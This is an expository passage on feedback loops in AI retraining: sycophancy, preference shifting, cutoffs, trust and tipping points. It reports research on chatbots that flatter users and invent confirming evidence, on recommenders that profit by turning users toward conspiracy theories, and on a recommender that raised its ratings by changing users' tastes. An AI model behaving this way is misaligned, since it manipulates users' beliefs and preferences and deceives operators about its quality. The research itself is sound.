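
The effects of a chatbot's agreement could also build up over many conversations. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. The sycophantic version did not make people significantly more certain of their views than a neutral one did. But it narrowed the gap between their inclination to ask friends and family for advice and their inclination to ask the chatbot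 by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. This shift appeared early and lasted until the study ended. It could affect later training data by changing which problems people bring to a chatbot.

Sycophancy also affects the ratings that developers train on. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers about 9% higher. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that making an ordinary chatbot more sycophantic lowered its ratings for usefulness and enjoyment. If ratings rise with sycophancy up to roughly the current level and then fall, training on them could settle near that level. The two studies used different tasks, so this is only a possibility.

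The table compares the main experiments. Those that found large effects from conversation measured them over the short term and compared very different conditions, such as no persuasion and a determined attempt to persuade.

| Experiment | Change to the system | Effect on beliefs or choices | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | Like-minded sources cut from 54% to 36% of the feed | Less than 0.12 s.d. | During the three-month treatment |
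| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched on | 0.12 s.d. | After about seven weeks |
| Liu and colleagues | Same-side videos raised from two to three in four | Mostly undetectable; at most 0.05 on a 0–1 scale | Right after about 23 minutes of viewing |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Persuasive conversation added | 9.4 points out of 100 on average | Immediately; about 40% remained after a month with GPT-4o |
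| Cheng and colleagues | Sycophantic chatbot instead of a less agreeable one | 1.03 points on a 7-point scale | Immediately |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary chatbot added | Opposing choices 0.22 s.d. closer | Immediately |

### Averages that hide large changes

Each effect in the table is an average or a difference between averages. The Wasserstein distance is also an average, so drastic changes in a few people add little to ε, however serious they are for those people.

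They are also easy to miss. If just under 2.4% of users shifted by 5 s.d. and nobody else moved, the average effect would still be below the Facebook experiment's limit of 0.12 s.d. Nyhan and colleagues found no significant effect in any of 272 subgroup tests. However, these tests divided users by characteristics such as ideology and digital literacy, so they could miss vulnerable people spread across all the groups.

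When people's beliefs move in opposite directions, the average can stay the same while the Wasserstein distance grows. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) prove that an agreeable chatbot could have this effect even on people who reason perfectly from the evidence they think they have. Suppose 100 people each give hypothesis A a probability of 30% and hypothesis B a probability of 70%. Each person picks one hypothesis to discuss, with a 30% chance of picking A, so about 30 people pick A. The chatbot then invents examples that fit the chosen hypothesis, and the person mistakes them for independent evidence.

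After enough examples, the 30 people are almost certain of A and the other 70 of B. The average probability of A is still 30%, so comparing averages would show no effect. But the probability has moved by 0.7 for 30 people and by 0.3 for 70, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.42.

Batista and Griffiths also gave 557 people a puzzle in which they had to work out the rule behind a sequence of three numbers, using further examples from a chatbot. The rule was that all the numbers were even. When the chatbot drew its examples at random from sequences that fit the rule, 29.5% of people found it. With an ordinary chatbot, only 5.9% did, and the group's confidence rose about as much as that of people whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses. Similarly, in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a less sycophantic chatbot corrected more of novices' mistaken beliefs than a more sycophantic one.

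*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates extreme cases, in which users become convinced of something false. This happened very rarely when the chatbot was impartial, more often when it sometimes made up evidence, and more often still when it chose evidence that agreed with the user. The simulations show that this can happen even to rational users, but they don't show how often it happens to real ones.

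Whether rare cases like these threaten a convergence guarantee depends on how the guarantee measures change. The chi-squared divergence in the prediction-based guarantees gives extra weight to growth in small groups. If the share of people with an extreme belief grows from 0.1% to 1%, that adds 500 times as much to the divergence as the same 0.9-point increase in a group that makes up half the population. A chatbot that creates a small group of extreme believers could therefore easily satisfy a condition based on the Wasserstein distance but violate one based on the chi-squared divergence.

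## How exposure to a system changes preferences

People's tastes can change even when nobody tries to persuade them. A listener whose music service plays a lot of jazz may come to like jazz or get tired of it, and either change alters the data used for the next retraining.

### Choosing, liking and wanting

"Preference" can mean what people choose (clicks, plays and skips), what they say they like (ratings, or answers to questions such as which of two replies is better), or what they want (the goals and urges behind their choices and statements). Each can change without the others. A listener may play more jazz only because it now comes first on the page, or rate it higher only because the service has reworded its question. If she has come to want more jazz, she will also look for it elsewhere.

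Retraining data usually include only choices and stated preferences, because operators can't directly observe what people want. The convergence theorem doesn't require that information, since ε measures how far the recorded data move when the model changes, whatever the reason. But the reason affects how long the change lasts. Plays that depend on a song's position fall as soon as the song is moved down, while a new want can outlast the model that created it. A distribution map that depends only on the current model can't represent that lasting effect.

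A change in people's choices is weak evidence that their preferences have changed. In experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human for this in future. But they made that choice immediately after the conversation, so the effect may have been brief. Ibrahim and colleagues found a shift toward asking a chatbot for advice that lasted for the three weeks of their study.

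### Five doses of a friendly chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring a distribution map for preferences. The study used a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a language model's internal activations to change its behavior. The vector made Llama-3.1-70B seek a relationship with the user, for example by showing emotion, talking about itself and claiming to have lived through things. The dose is the number by which the vector is multiplied. A dose of 0 leaves the model unchanged, +1 makes it very warm, and −1 makes it cold and formal.

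The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Participants talked with their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, half of them about emotional topics and half about government policy. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again roughly a month later.

In a separate test with 297 people, the chatbot's perceived warmth rose linearly with the dose, while its coherence barely changed. The difference in dose is therefore a sensible measure of the distance between two of these chatbots. The parameters of a neural network usually don't provide such a measure.

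People rated the chatbot as more engaging as the dose rose to 0.5, but less engaging at 1 than at 0.5. Attachment to the chatbot, seeing it as a friend, and the intention to seek AI companionship in future also peaked at 0.5. Kirk and colleagues compare the reversal to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human.

### The steepest slope

The main results compare the average response at the two positive doses with the average response at the two negative doses. The average doses of the two pairs are 1.5 units apart, so dividing the difference in response by 1.5 gives the average slope.

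The steepest part of the curve must be steeper than that, because the response decreases between 0.5 and 1. Replacing the response at 1 with the higher response at 0.5 can only increase the difference, and it reduces the average distance to 1.25 units. The slope must therefore be at least the reported difference divided by 1.25 somewhere on the curve.

| Response, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Positive minus negative doses | Average slope per unit of dose | Steepest slope is at least |
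|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool | 14.5 | 9.7 | 11.6 |
| Finds the chatbot engaging | 7.4 | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| Is sad that the week's conversations are over | 6.0 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Intends to seek AI companionship | 5.8 | 3.9 | 4.7 |

The last column gives lower bounds on ε, with the model measured in doses and the data in points on each scale. The bound for seeing the chatbot as a friend is still 9.3 when computed from the low end of the confidence interval.

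One result implies an even steeper slope. At the end of the month, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. Of those at a dose of −1, 15.8% felt more negative about the chatbot afterward, compared with at most 3.5% at any other dose. The share therefore fell by at least 12.3 percentage points over half a unit, or about 25 points per unit. This estimate probably rests on fewer than 40 people, so the true slope could be much lower.

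The experiment can't show whether the response is smooth between doses. The researchers fitted curves through five points, so a sudden drop at a dose of 0.8 would look the same as a gradual decline from 0.5 to 1.

Successive commercial chatbots probably differ by much less than a full dose. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. In another of their tests, one unit of dose raised a similar score by about 2.4 points, so a year's rise corresponds to roughly 0.4 units, though different models graded the two tests. At the average slope, a 0.4-unit increase would move users about 4 points toward seeing the chatbot as a friend. The median 2025 model corresponded to a dose of 0.28, close to the peak, where the curve should be flatter.

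Feedback through this scale would keep retraining from settling only if the developer reacted very strongly. At a slope of 12 points per unit of dose, the feedback slope b reaches 1 only if the developer responds to each 12-point rise in users' answers by adding a full unit of dose, which is half the range in the experiment. A developer who simply kept the most engaging dose would stop near 0.5 because of the reversal.

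### Liking falls while wanting rises

The average of these slopes fell over the month from about 7 points per unit to less than 3. In the first session, people found the chatbots with positive doses 11 points more engaging than those with negative doses. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people came to find the warm chatbots less engaging and the cold ones more so. If the gap shrank by the same fraction each session, that fraction was about 5%.

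Meanwhile, participants' sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and faster with more relationship-seeking chatbots. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. A month of using a relationship-seeking chatbot made people more likely to intend to seek AI companionship, whereas a single session had no detectable effect a month later. About 23% of participants came to like their chatbot less while becoming sadder to leave it. The researchers estimate that one more person joins this group for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

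A developer who retrained on ratings would see warmth affect them less over time, even as users grew more attached. Warmth might have a growing effect on how often people came back, but we can't tell from this experiment because participants were paid to complete their sessions.

The evidence on wanting is also less direct than it sounds, because sadness and intentions were self-reported. Choosing to say goodbye was a better test because it took time, but people at positive doses did not choose it significantly more often than people at negative doses. Goodbyes were most common at moderately warm doses, but they were also frequent at the coldest dose.

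The response also depends on what the developer asks people to rate. The same people rated the same models on helpfulness and engagement. Averaged over the month, they rated positive doses only 0.2 points more helpful than negative ones (95% interval −1.9 to 2.3), so retraining on helpfulness would give the developer little reason to change the dose. Retraining on engagement would favor a warmer chatbot.

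### Changing stated preferences through the interface

An operator can shift stated preferences without changing the model or what people want. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught participants a game in which they drive a vehicle across a grid. Players lose a point for each move, gain a point for a coin, and gain 50 for reaching the destination. Participants then compared pairs of short paths and said which they preferred. The researchers set the goal, so they knew what participants were supposed to want.

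An algorithm that learns a goal from such comparisons needs an assumption about how people make them. Under the "partial return" rule, people prefer the path that earns more points. Under the "regret" rule, they prefer the path that gives up fewer points compared with the best possible driving. Under both rules, the probability that a person prefers the path that is better by x points is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

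Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the destination. Path A makes three moves away from it and collects two coins, which scores −1. Path B makes three moves toward it and collects nothing, which scores −3. A is 2 points better by partial return, so people should choose it 88% of the time. But A leaves the vehicle eight moves from the destination and B leaves it only two, so the best possible final score is 41 after A and 45 after B. B is therefore 4 points better by regret, and people with the same goal should choose A only 2% of the time.

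Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move people toward one rule or the other in three ways:

- They displayed each path's partial return or regret on the screen, without telling people to use it. The 124 participants included in the analysis, among them a control group, labeled 35 to 50 pairs each. Answers moved significantly closer to whichever rule the display favored.
- They trained people to calculate one of the two quantities. With ten people in each group, this also worked for both rules. When people trained in one game and answered in another, the effect carried over for partial return but not for regret, perhaps because regret is more tiring to work out.
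- They changed only the wording of the question. This moved answers in the intended direction, but the effect was significant only for some rules and settings.

If a developer redesigns the rating screen between two rounds, the change in the data can look like a response to the new model. The estimate of b from three successive models would then be wrong, just as it is when tastes drift for unrelated reasons. Keeping the interface fixed avoids this error. The experiments compared separate designs rather than varying one design by degrees, so they don't give a slope. Raters with goals of their own might also be harder to steer than people who had just learned a game.

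Closer agreement with a rule does not always produce a better model. Training people to use regret led the algorithm to learn a near-optimal goal more often, while training them to use partial return gave comparatively poor results even though their answers matched that rule more closely. Raters may also change their answers on purpose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it the norms they wanted, much as music listeners changed their use of likes.

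### Three rules for how tastes change

To predict how a recommender would change preferences before it is deployed, researchers need a rule for how each viewing changes a person's taste. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) proposes three, each based on a known psychological effect. A list of numbers p represents a person's taste, and a list v represents an item. The person's rating of the item is the sum of the products of matching entries, plus noise. In each rule, a number g between 0 and 1 sets how fast taste changes.

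**Mere exposure** is the tendency to like familiar things more. Each viewing moves taste a fixed fraction of the way toward the item:

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + g(vₜ − pₜ).

This rule is smooth. If the recommender had shown an item one unit away from vₜ, the next taste would differ by g. Repetition makes the difference larger. With g = 0.1, ten viewings of the same item move taste 65% of the way to it.

Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments testing whether repeated exposure to something makes people like it more, many with meaningless stimuli such as unfamiliar written characters. In a study closer to what recommender systems do, Paul Hekkert and colleagues (2013) repeatedly showed people pictures of invented products with different proportions. Each additional exposure raised a product's attractiveness rating by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 points when the exposure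 drew attention to the product's unfamiliarity.

**Operant conditioning** is the tendency to repeat what turned out well and avoid what turned out badly. In the model, what matters is the surprise s, which is the arctangent of the latest rating minus a weighted average of earlier ratings:

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + g|s|(sign(s)·vₜ − pₜ).

A pleasant surprise moves taste toward the item, and a disappointment moves it toward the item's opposite. (The paper's printed formula for surprise has the reverse sign, which contradicts its explanation.)

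This rule is continuous, because a surprise near zero has almost no effect, but it has a kink at zero, where the strength of the response changes abruptly. Suppose taste has a single entry, currently 0.9, and the item is at 1. A small pleasant surprise moves taste by 0.1gs, while an equally small disappointment moves it back by 1.9g|s|, or 19 times as far.

The evidence for this rule in humans is less direct. In one simulated shopping experiment, many people chose between two online shops according to rewards such as lower prices or faster delivery. This shows that rewards change behavior, but Curmei and colleagues acknowledge that they had to assume rewards also change preferences.

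**Hedonic adaptation** is the tendency of enjoyment to return to its usual level. Taste drifts back to a fixed baseline p*:

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + g(p* − pₜ).

The item doesn't appear in this formula, so what the recommender shows has no effect on taste. The response is therefore smooth, with a sensitivity of zero.

In one experiment, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute of listening. In another, enjoyment of a painting fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings. These studies support a decline in enjoyment but fit the formula poorly, because people tired of the particular song or painting. Under the formula, their taste would have drifted in the same way if they had heard a different song.

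Mere exposure and hedonic adaptation can predict opposite effects of repetition. In Kirk's data, ratings for warm chatbots fell and ratings for cold ones rose, which looks more like adaptation. If familiarity had been the main influence, both should have risen.

### What the rules imply for retraining

Combining mere exposure at rate m with hedonic adaptation at rate h gives a simple retraining loop. If a music service keeps playing songs at v, taste settles at

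(mv + hp*)/(m + h).

A one-unit change in v therefore moves the settled taste by m/(m + h). If the service then retrains and plays songs at k times the new taste, the feedback slope is b = km/(m + h).

Curmei and colleagues use m = 0.1 and h = 0.01 in simulations. If the service matches current taste exactly (k = 1), b is 0.91 and the loop converges slowly. If it always plays songs 20% more extreme than current taste (k = 1.2), b is 1.09, and taste moves away from the stable point until the service runs out of more extreme songs. With k still at 1.2, raising h to 0.03 lowers b to 0.92, and the loop converges again. Whether retraining converges therefore depends on the ratio of m to h, which nobody has measured on a real service.

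Even if people's tastes change smoothly with what they are shown, the retraining loop may not be smooth. A system that always shows the item with the highest predicted rating can produce the same jumps as one that always gives the highest-scoring answer. Choosing items at random, with higher probabilities for higher predicted ratings, removes the jumps here too.

In simulations by Curmei and colleagues, mere exposure made a user's taste converge to a single repeated item when the system always showed the top item, but taste kept changing when the system chose items at random. With operant conditioning, interest in a repeated item grew until the item no longer exceeded the user's expectations. A small disappointment then caused the user to lose almost all interest before the cycle began again.

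All these results come from simulated users. The researchers know of no psychological evidence for the boom and bust, and they suggest it may reveal a flaw in their formula. They left the last step of their method, a comparison with data from a real recommender, to future work. They also criticize earlier models in which repeated recommendations make a preference grow without limit, since nobody's interest in a topic is infinite. Divergence in a simulation may therefore come from an unrealistic rule rather than from how people behave.

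In one simulation, a recommender showed users only items in the direction their taste had just moved, which kept their taste moving. It achieved higher ratings and more variety than the random recommender, even though the random recommender gives the best possible trade-off between the two when taste is fixed. An operator relying on these usual measures could conclude that it was the better system and miss that it did better by changing users' tastes.

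### When the objective changes too

In ordinary performative prediction, deploying a model can change the data but not the loss. A traffic forecast, for example, may change how many cars use a road, but the operator can still judge the forecast by its error. When the data are people's own evaluations, a change in their preferences also changes the standard the operator uses to judge the system.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize how preferences change in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, each person has a cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and a separate reward function for each state. The system's actions can change the person's state, so the same action can earn a different reward after the change than before it.

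In the main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob originally values being shown them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values them at +100, but he returns to his original state if the system leaves him alone. If the system shows him conspiracy theories ten times and each showing is scored by his preferences at that moment, the total is −100 plus nine times 100, or 800. If all ten are scored by his original preferences, the total is −1,000.

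Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning use the first method, because they count each click when it occurs. If such a recommender plans more than two steps ahead, it gains by converting Bob.

An operator can retrain repeatedly without planning ahead. Suppose that in each round the operator learns Bob's current reward function and deploys the action Bob now rates highest. If Bob starts with his original preferences, the operator leaves him alone and they don't change. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the operator keeps showing him conspiracy theories and he remains one. Both policies are performatively stable, so the starting point determines where retraining settles, as with the search rankings.

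We can't tell from Bob's ratings which policy is better, because he approves of each one while he lives under it. The same problem affects performative reinforcement learning, where ε_r limits how much rewards can change with the deployed policy. That limit covers changes in what people enjoy along with every other change in rewards, so retraining can converge to a policy that scores well only under the preferences it produced.

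A developer could keep the objective fixed by learning someone's reward function once and never updating it, but this can lock in the person's initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a user who at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging these patterns, even if the user would otherwise have come to question them.

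The researchers compare eight possible objectives for a system that can change what people want. All eight have flaws. Some reward influence that people might reject, and others are so cautious that in many settings the best action is to do nothing. Bob's case is hypothetical, with numbers chosen to make the conflict clear. The researchers also point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable, so the mathematics alone may not determine which preferences should count.

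## Responses that jump at cutoffs, errors and tipping points

Tastes and opinions mostly seem to change gradually, but some responses can switch for a whole population at once, such as when an institution acts on a cutoff, users lose trust in a system, or people copy one another. If an arbitrarily small change in the model can cause such a switch, no finite ε exists, and the classical guarantee fails no matter which loss the operator chooses.

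### A target that flips

Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which retraining never converges. The model is a single prediction θ between 0 and 1. In Farina and Perdomo's version, the outcome is 1 if θ is at most ½ and 0 otherwise. The loss is squared error, so each retraining sets θ to the outcome that the previous model produced. A prediction of 0 leads to an outcome of 1, so the next model predicts 1. That leads to an outcome of 0, so the model after that predicts 0, and the cycle repeats.

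No stable model exists, because retraining always changes the prediction. If θ is at most ½, the outcome is 1 and retraining moves the prediction to 1. If θ is above ½, the outcome is 0 and retraining moves the prediction to 0. The loss meets every condition the theorem places on it, so the instability comes only from the jump in the outcome at θ = ½.

Retraining also gives the worst possible loss here. Each new model's prediction is off by 1, for a loss of 1, while always predicting ½ would give a loss of 0.25.

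A self-defeating jump can make retraining oscillate, but a self-fulfilling jump lets it settle at a point that depends on where it started. For example, suppose the outcome is 0 when θ is at most ½ and 1 when it is above. Predictions of 0 and 1 then both come true, and retraining reaches one of them in a single round.

Differences in people's cutoffs can smooth a self-defeating jump. Suppose the cutoffs are normally distributed around ½ with standard deviation σ. A prediction of ½ is now stable, because half of the outcomes are 1. The feedback slope there is about −0.4/σ. With σ = 0.5, retraining from 0 gives predictions of 0.84, 0.25, 0.69 and 0.35, and converges to ½. With σ = 0.1, the slope is −4 and the predictions still alternate between almost exactly 0 and 1.

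If crossing the cutoff changes the outcome by J instead of 1, the slope is −0.4J/σ. Retraining then converges from any starting point if σ, the spread of cutoffs, is more than 0.4J, so less spread is enough when the jump is smaller.

### A school system that acts on a cutoff

Farina and Perdomo give Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System as an example of an institution that acts on a cutoff. The system ran from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). It estimated each middle-school student's probability of graduating from high school on time and labeled the student as low, moderate or high risk. A student was high risk if the estimate plus a margin of about 0.03 fell below 0.785, so the cutoff for the estimate itself was about 0.755. The state recommended, but did not require, that schools attend to high-risk students first.

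*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared students who scored just above or below a cutoff, since such students should be alike except for their labels. Farina and Perdomo write that the study showed empirically that graduation has a "discontinuous jump" at the cutoff.

| Change of label | Students compared | Change in on-time graduation | 95% interval |
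|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |

Both intervals include zero, and the researchers state several times that they can't rule out that the system had no effect. For the high-risk label, a 75% interval excludes zero, but that is a weak standard of evidence. Because the study is compatible with either a sizable jump or no jump, the 2026 paper, which shares an author with it (Juan Perdomo), overstates its findings.

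Farina and Perdomo's inequality is also misleading. In it, students below the cutoff are much more likely to graduate than students above it, which could be true only for students right at the cutoff. Across all students, those below the cutoff are less likely to graduate. Fewer than 70% of high-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk and nearly 97% of low-risk students.

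Other evidence on early warning systems is no stronger. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues describe a US trial with 73 schools and about 38,000 students. After a year, the schools with a warning system had slightly less chronic absence but no detectable difference in suspensions or low grades. *The Causal Effect of First-Time Academic Failure on University Dropout* (2026) estimates that university students who narrowly fail a course are less likely to drop out over the next two years than those who narrowly pass. That result is about the effect of a grade rather than a prediction, and it applies only to students near the pass mark.

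### A jump for each student, a weak response overall

Even if the 4.8-point jump is real, a small change in the model may have changed Wisconsin's data only slightly. The moderate label covered estimates from about 0.755 to 0.815 and went to about 6% of students, so roughly 1% of students lay in each 0.01 of the scale. If a retrained model lowered every estimate by 0.01, about 1% of students would move from moderate to high risk, and another 1% from low to moderate. The statewide graduation rate would then rise by 1% of 4.8 points plus 1% of 2.2 points, or about 0.07 points.

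Predictions fell by 1 point and graduation rose by 0.07, so the feedback slope for a uniform shift is about −0.07. The top ends of both intervals would give −0.19. Both slopes are far from the −1 at which retraining would stop converging.

A flexible model could still alternate between two predictions for particular groups. Suppose that among students with identical records, 74% graduate with a moderate label and 78.8% with a high-risk label. A model that predicts 74% gives them the high-risk label, and 78.8% graduate. The retrained model predicts 78.8% and gives them the moderate label, so the rate falls back to 74%. The same happens to any group whose graduation rate without the high-risk label is between 70.7% and 75.5%. If each percentage point in that range contains 1% of students, about 5% of students are in such groups.

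The state would have seen this as a slow swing rather than a yearly flip, because it trained each year's model on the five most recent cohorts whose outcomes were known. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21, for example, learned from students who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. If each model predicts the group's average over its five cohorts, the group gets the high-risk label for six years, loses it for eight, and then gets it back. An analyst could easily mistake this for a change in the students themselves.

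Wisconsin's records are also too short to show a cycle like this. Scores are available only from 2013–14. On the same schedule, the first model trained entirely on students who had received scores would have been the 2022–23 model, just before the system ended.

The alternation could disappear if schools responded at different scores. About a third of districts did not log in to see the scores in a typical year, which makes the average jump smaller but does not smooth it. Schools could smooth it by setting their own cutoffs on the continuous score. For a jump of 4.8 points, a spread of about 2 points between schools' cutoffs would be enough for retraining to converge. The state's common label makes such a spread less likely because it gives every school the same cutoff. When applicants know such a cutoff and can game it, they add a jump of their own, as an earlier section described.

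### Losing trust after an error

People who use a model's predictions can stop using them. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments, with 2,367 participants in total, on what happens when people see a model make mistakes. Participants forecast how well business students had done or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. They then chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's. In four of the experiments, some participants saw the model's forecasts next to the true answers before choosing.

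The model forecast better than the humans in every study, yet people who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it. This was true even of people who had seen it outperform the human, although for them the difference was not significant in one of the four studies. Seeing the humans make larger errors than the model did not significantly reduce people's willingness to rely on human forecasts.

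The loss of trust was partial. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model fell by about 0.4 to 0.5 points in the two student studies and by 0.2 to 0.3 points in the two airline studies. In the larger airline study, among people who thought the model more likely than themselves to make perfect forecasts, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. Each person either keeps the model or drops it, but a difference of 8 percentage points is far from a whole population abandoning a model at its first mistake.

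Results across the tasks suggest a gradual response. Human forecasters made 15% to 29% more error than the model in the student task and 90% to 97% more in the airline task, and confidence fell less in the airline task. However, the tasks and participants differed in other ways too. Dietvorst and colleagues did not vary the model's accuracy within a task, so the experiments don't give a curve of trust against error.

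Later work shows that the response depends on how people use the model. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use imperfect algorithms if they can modify them, even slightly. Psychologists have also documented the opposite tendency, where people follow an algorithm's advice more readily than a person's, which they call algorithm appreciation. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked people to judge answers to economic questions and found no sign that they favored answers labeled as human. That experiment tested attitudes to algorithms in general rather than reactions to seeing one fail.

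Trust can produce the alternating example when people use predictions to prevent the predicted events. Suppose nurses act on a model's warnings and prevent most of the emergencies it forecasts. The warnings then look like false alarms to the nurses and in the next model's training data. If all the nurses stopped acting on the warnings at once, the emergencies would return, the next model would predict them correctly, and trust might recover. If each nurse stopped after a different number of apparent errors, the change would be gradual. Social influence could make it abrupt again, for example if the whole ward stopped after hearing one alarming story.

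When people lose trust in a system and stop using it, the operator might first notice this as missing data. The operator then trains the next model on data from those who stayed. If the model worked worst for the people who left, its measured accuracy can rise even while its reputation is falling.

### Updates that break expectations

Retraining can damage trust even when it improves the model. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, studied people who learn from experience when a model is reliable and override it when it isn't. An update is compatible with that experience if it introduces no errors where the old model was right. In an experiment, people worked with a model for 75 rounds before an update that violated what they had learned. The update made the teams perform worse, as Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* reports.

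A small calculation shows how a better model can produce worse decisions. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 cases, and its user has learned to recognize the other 20. The user decides those cases alone and gets 14 right, so the team gets 94 right. Now consider two updates that each raise the model's accuracy to 85:

- One update corrects 5 of the old errors and adds none. The user carries on as before, and the team still gets 94 right.
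- The other corrects 15 old errors but adds 10 new ones among the 80 cases where the user trusts the model. The team now gets only 84 right, until the user relearns when to trust it.

Whether this counts as a jump depends on how we measure the change in the model. Both updates raise accuracy by 5 points, but the first has no effect on the team, while after the second the team makes 10 fewer correct decisions. The first update changes 5 predictions and the second changes 25, so if we count changed predictions, the larger response follows the larger change. This supports measuring sensitivity by changes in predictions.

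In *Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions*, Jessica Hullman connects this research to the sensitivity assumption. Hullman suggests that a small change in a model's parameters could change people's responses disproportionately if it conflicts with what they expect of the model, because they might stop trusting the model and make all the decisions themselves. This is a conjecture, and Hullman does not measure the response.

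Operators can reduce the problem by changing how they retrain. In three high-stakes classification tasks, Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary training did not produce compatible updates. They propose adding a term to the loss that penalizes errors the previous model did not make, so that users have less to relearn. According to Microsoft's account, some updates can be made more compatible with little loss of accuracy, while others lose a significant amount.

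### The replacement of GPT-4o

The best-known reaction to a model update came after OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o, until then ChatGPT's default model, from the list users could choose from. Many users protested online. Some had built their work around the old model, and others wrote that they had lost a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users. He later wrote on X that some people's attachment to particular models felt different from and stronger than attachment to earlier technology, and that suddenly removing the old models had been a mistake.

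The reaction was fast and large enough to change the company's decision, but it is hard to say what share of users reacted, because people who didn't mind the change had little reason to post about it. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would permanently withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates how many users were originally attached to the model, because free users could no longer choose it and others had had months to adapt. Still, as with rare changes of belief, even a strong reaction adds almost nothing to ε if so few people share it.

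We can't separate the effect of the new model's personality from the effects of everything else that changed that day. Users also lost the ability to choose a model. Altman said the component that routes each question to a suitable version of GPT-5 had failed for part of the launch day, which made the system seem less capable than it was. A cleaner test would have moved randomly chosen groups of users to GPT-5 at different times and let only some of them keep access to the old model.

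Updates of this kind synchronize the responses of people who would otherwise react at different times. One user might have stopped using GPT-4o in June and another in November, but its removal affected all users in the same week. They could also read one another's complaints, which may have turned private disappointment into collective protest.

OpenAI's adjustments to its models changed direction during 2025. In April it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering, and it later wrote that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. In August, after complaints that GPT-5 was too formal, it made that model warmer. A few decisions by a company's staff are not evidence of an oscillating training loop, although from outside the sequence looks a little like the alternating example.

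### When one person's threshold depends on the others

Social influence can produce a jump even if no institution sets a cutoff. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) imagined a crowd of 100 people who might riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the second person's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and everyone else's stays the same, nobody joins the first person, and participation falls from 100 to 1.

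The crowd becomes a retraining problem if an app predicts attendance at an event and each person goes when the forecast is at least their threshold. In the original crowd, a forecast of 0 brings one person. The retrained forecast of 1 brings two, and the forecast rises by one each round until it reaches 100. In the altered crowd, a forecast of 1 brings only one person, so the forecast stays at 1. Starting from a forecast of 2 would still lead to 100, so both 1 and 100 are stable.

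The feedback slope b is now the number of extra people who attend when the forecast rises by one. In the original crowd, b is exactly 1 until everybody attends. One person matters so much because a slope of 1 is the borderline between settling and running away.

More variety in thresholds does not always make such a crowd more stable. Granovetter also considered normally distributed thresholds with a mean of 25. The table shows the forecast that retraining eventually reaches when it starts from 0.

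| Standard deviation of thresholds | Final attendance, out of 100 | Feedback slope there |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.21 |
| 12 | 4.0 | 0.72 |
| 12.2 | 5.5 | 0.91 |
| 12.3 | nearly 100 | nearly 0 |

Raising the standard deviation of thresholds from 12.2 to 12.3 moves attendance from about 6 to nearly 100, because more people have low thresholds and their attendance leads the rest to attend. A standard deviation above 40 removes the tipping point, because b is then below 1 at every level of attendance. Only one stable forecast exists, and retraining always reaches it.

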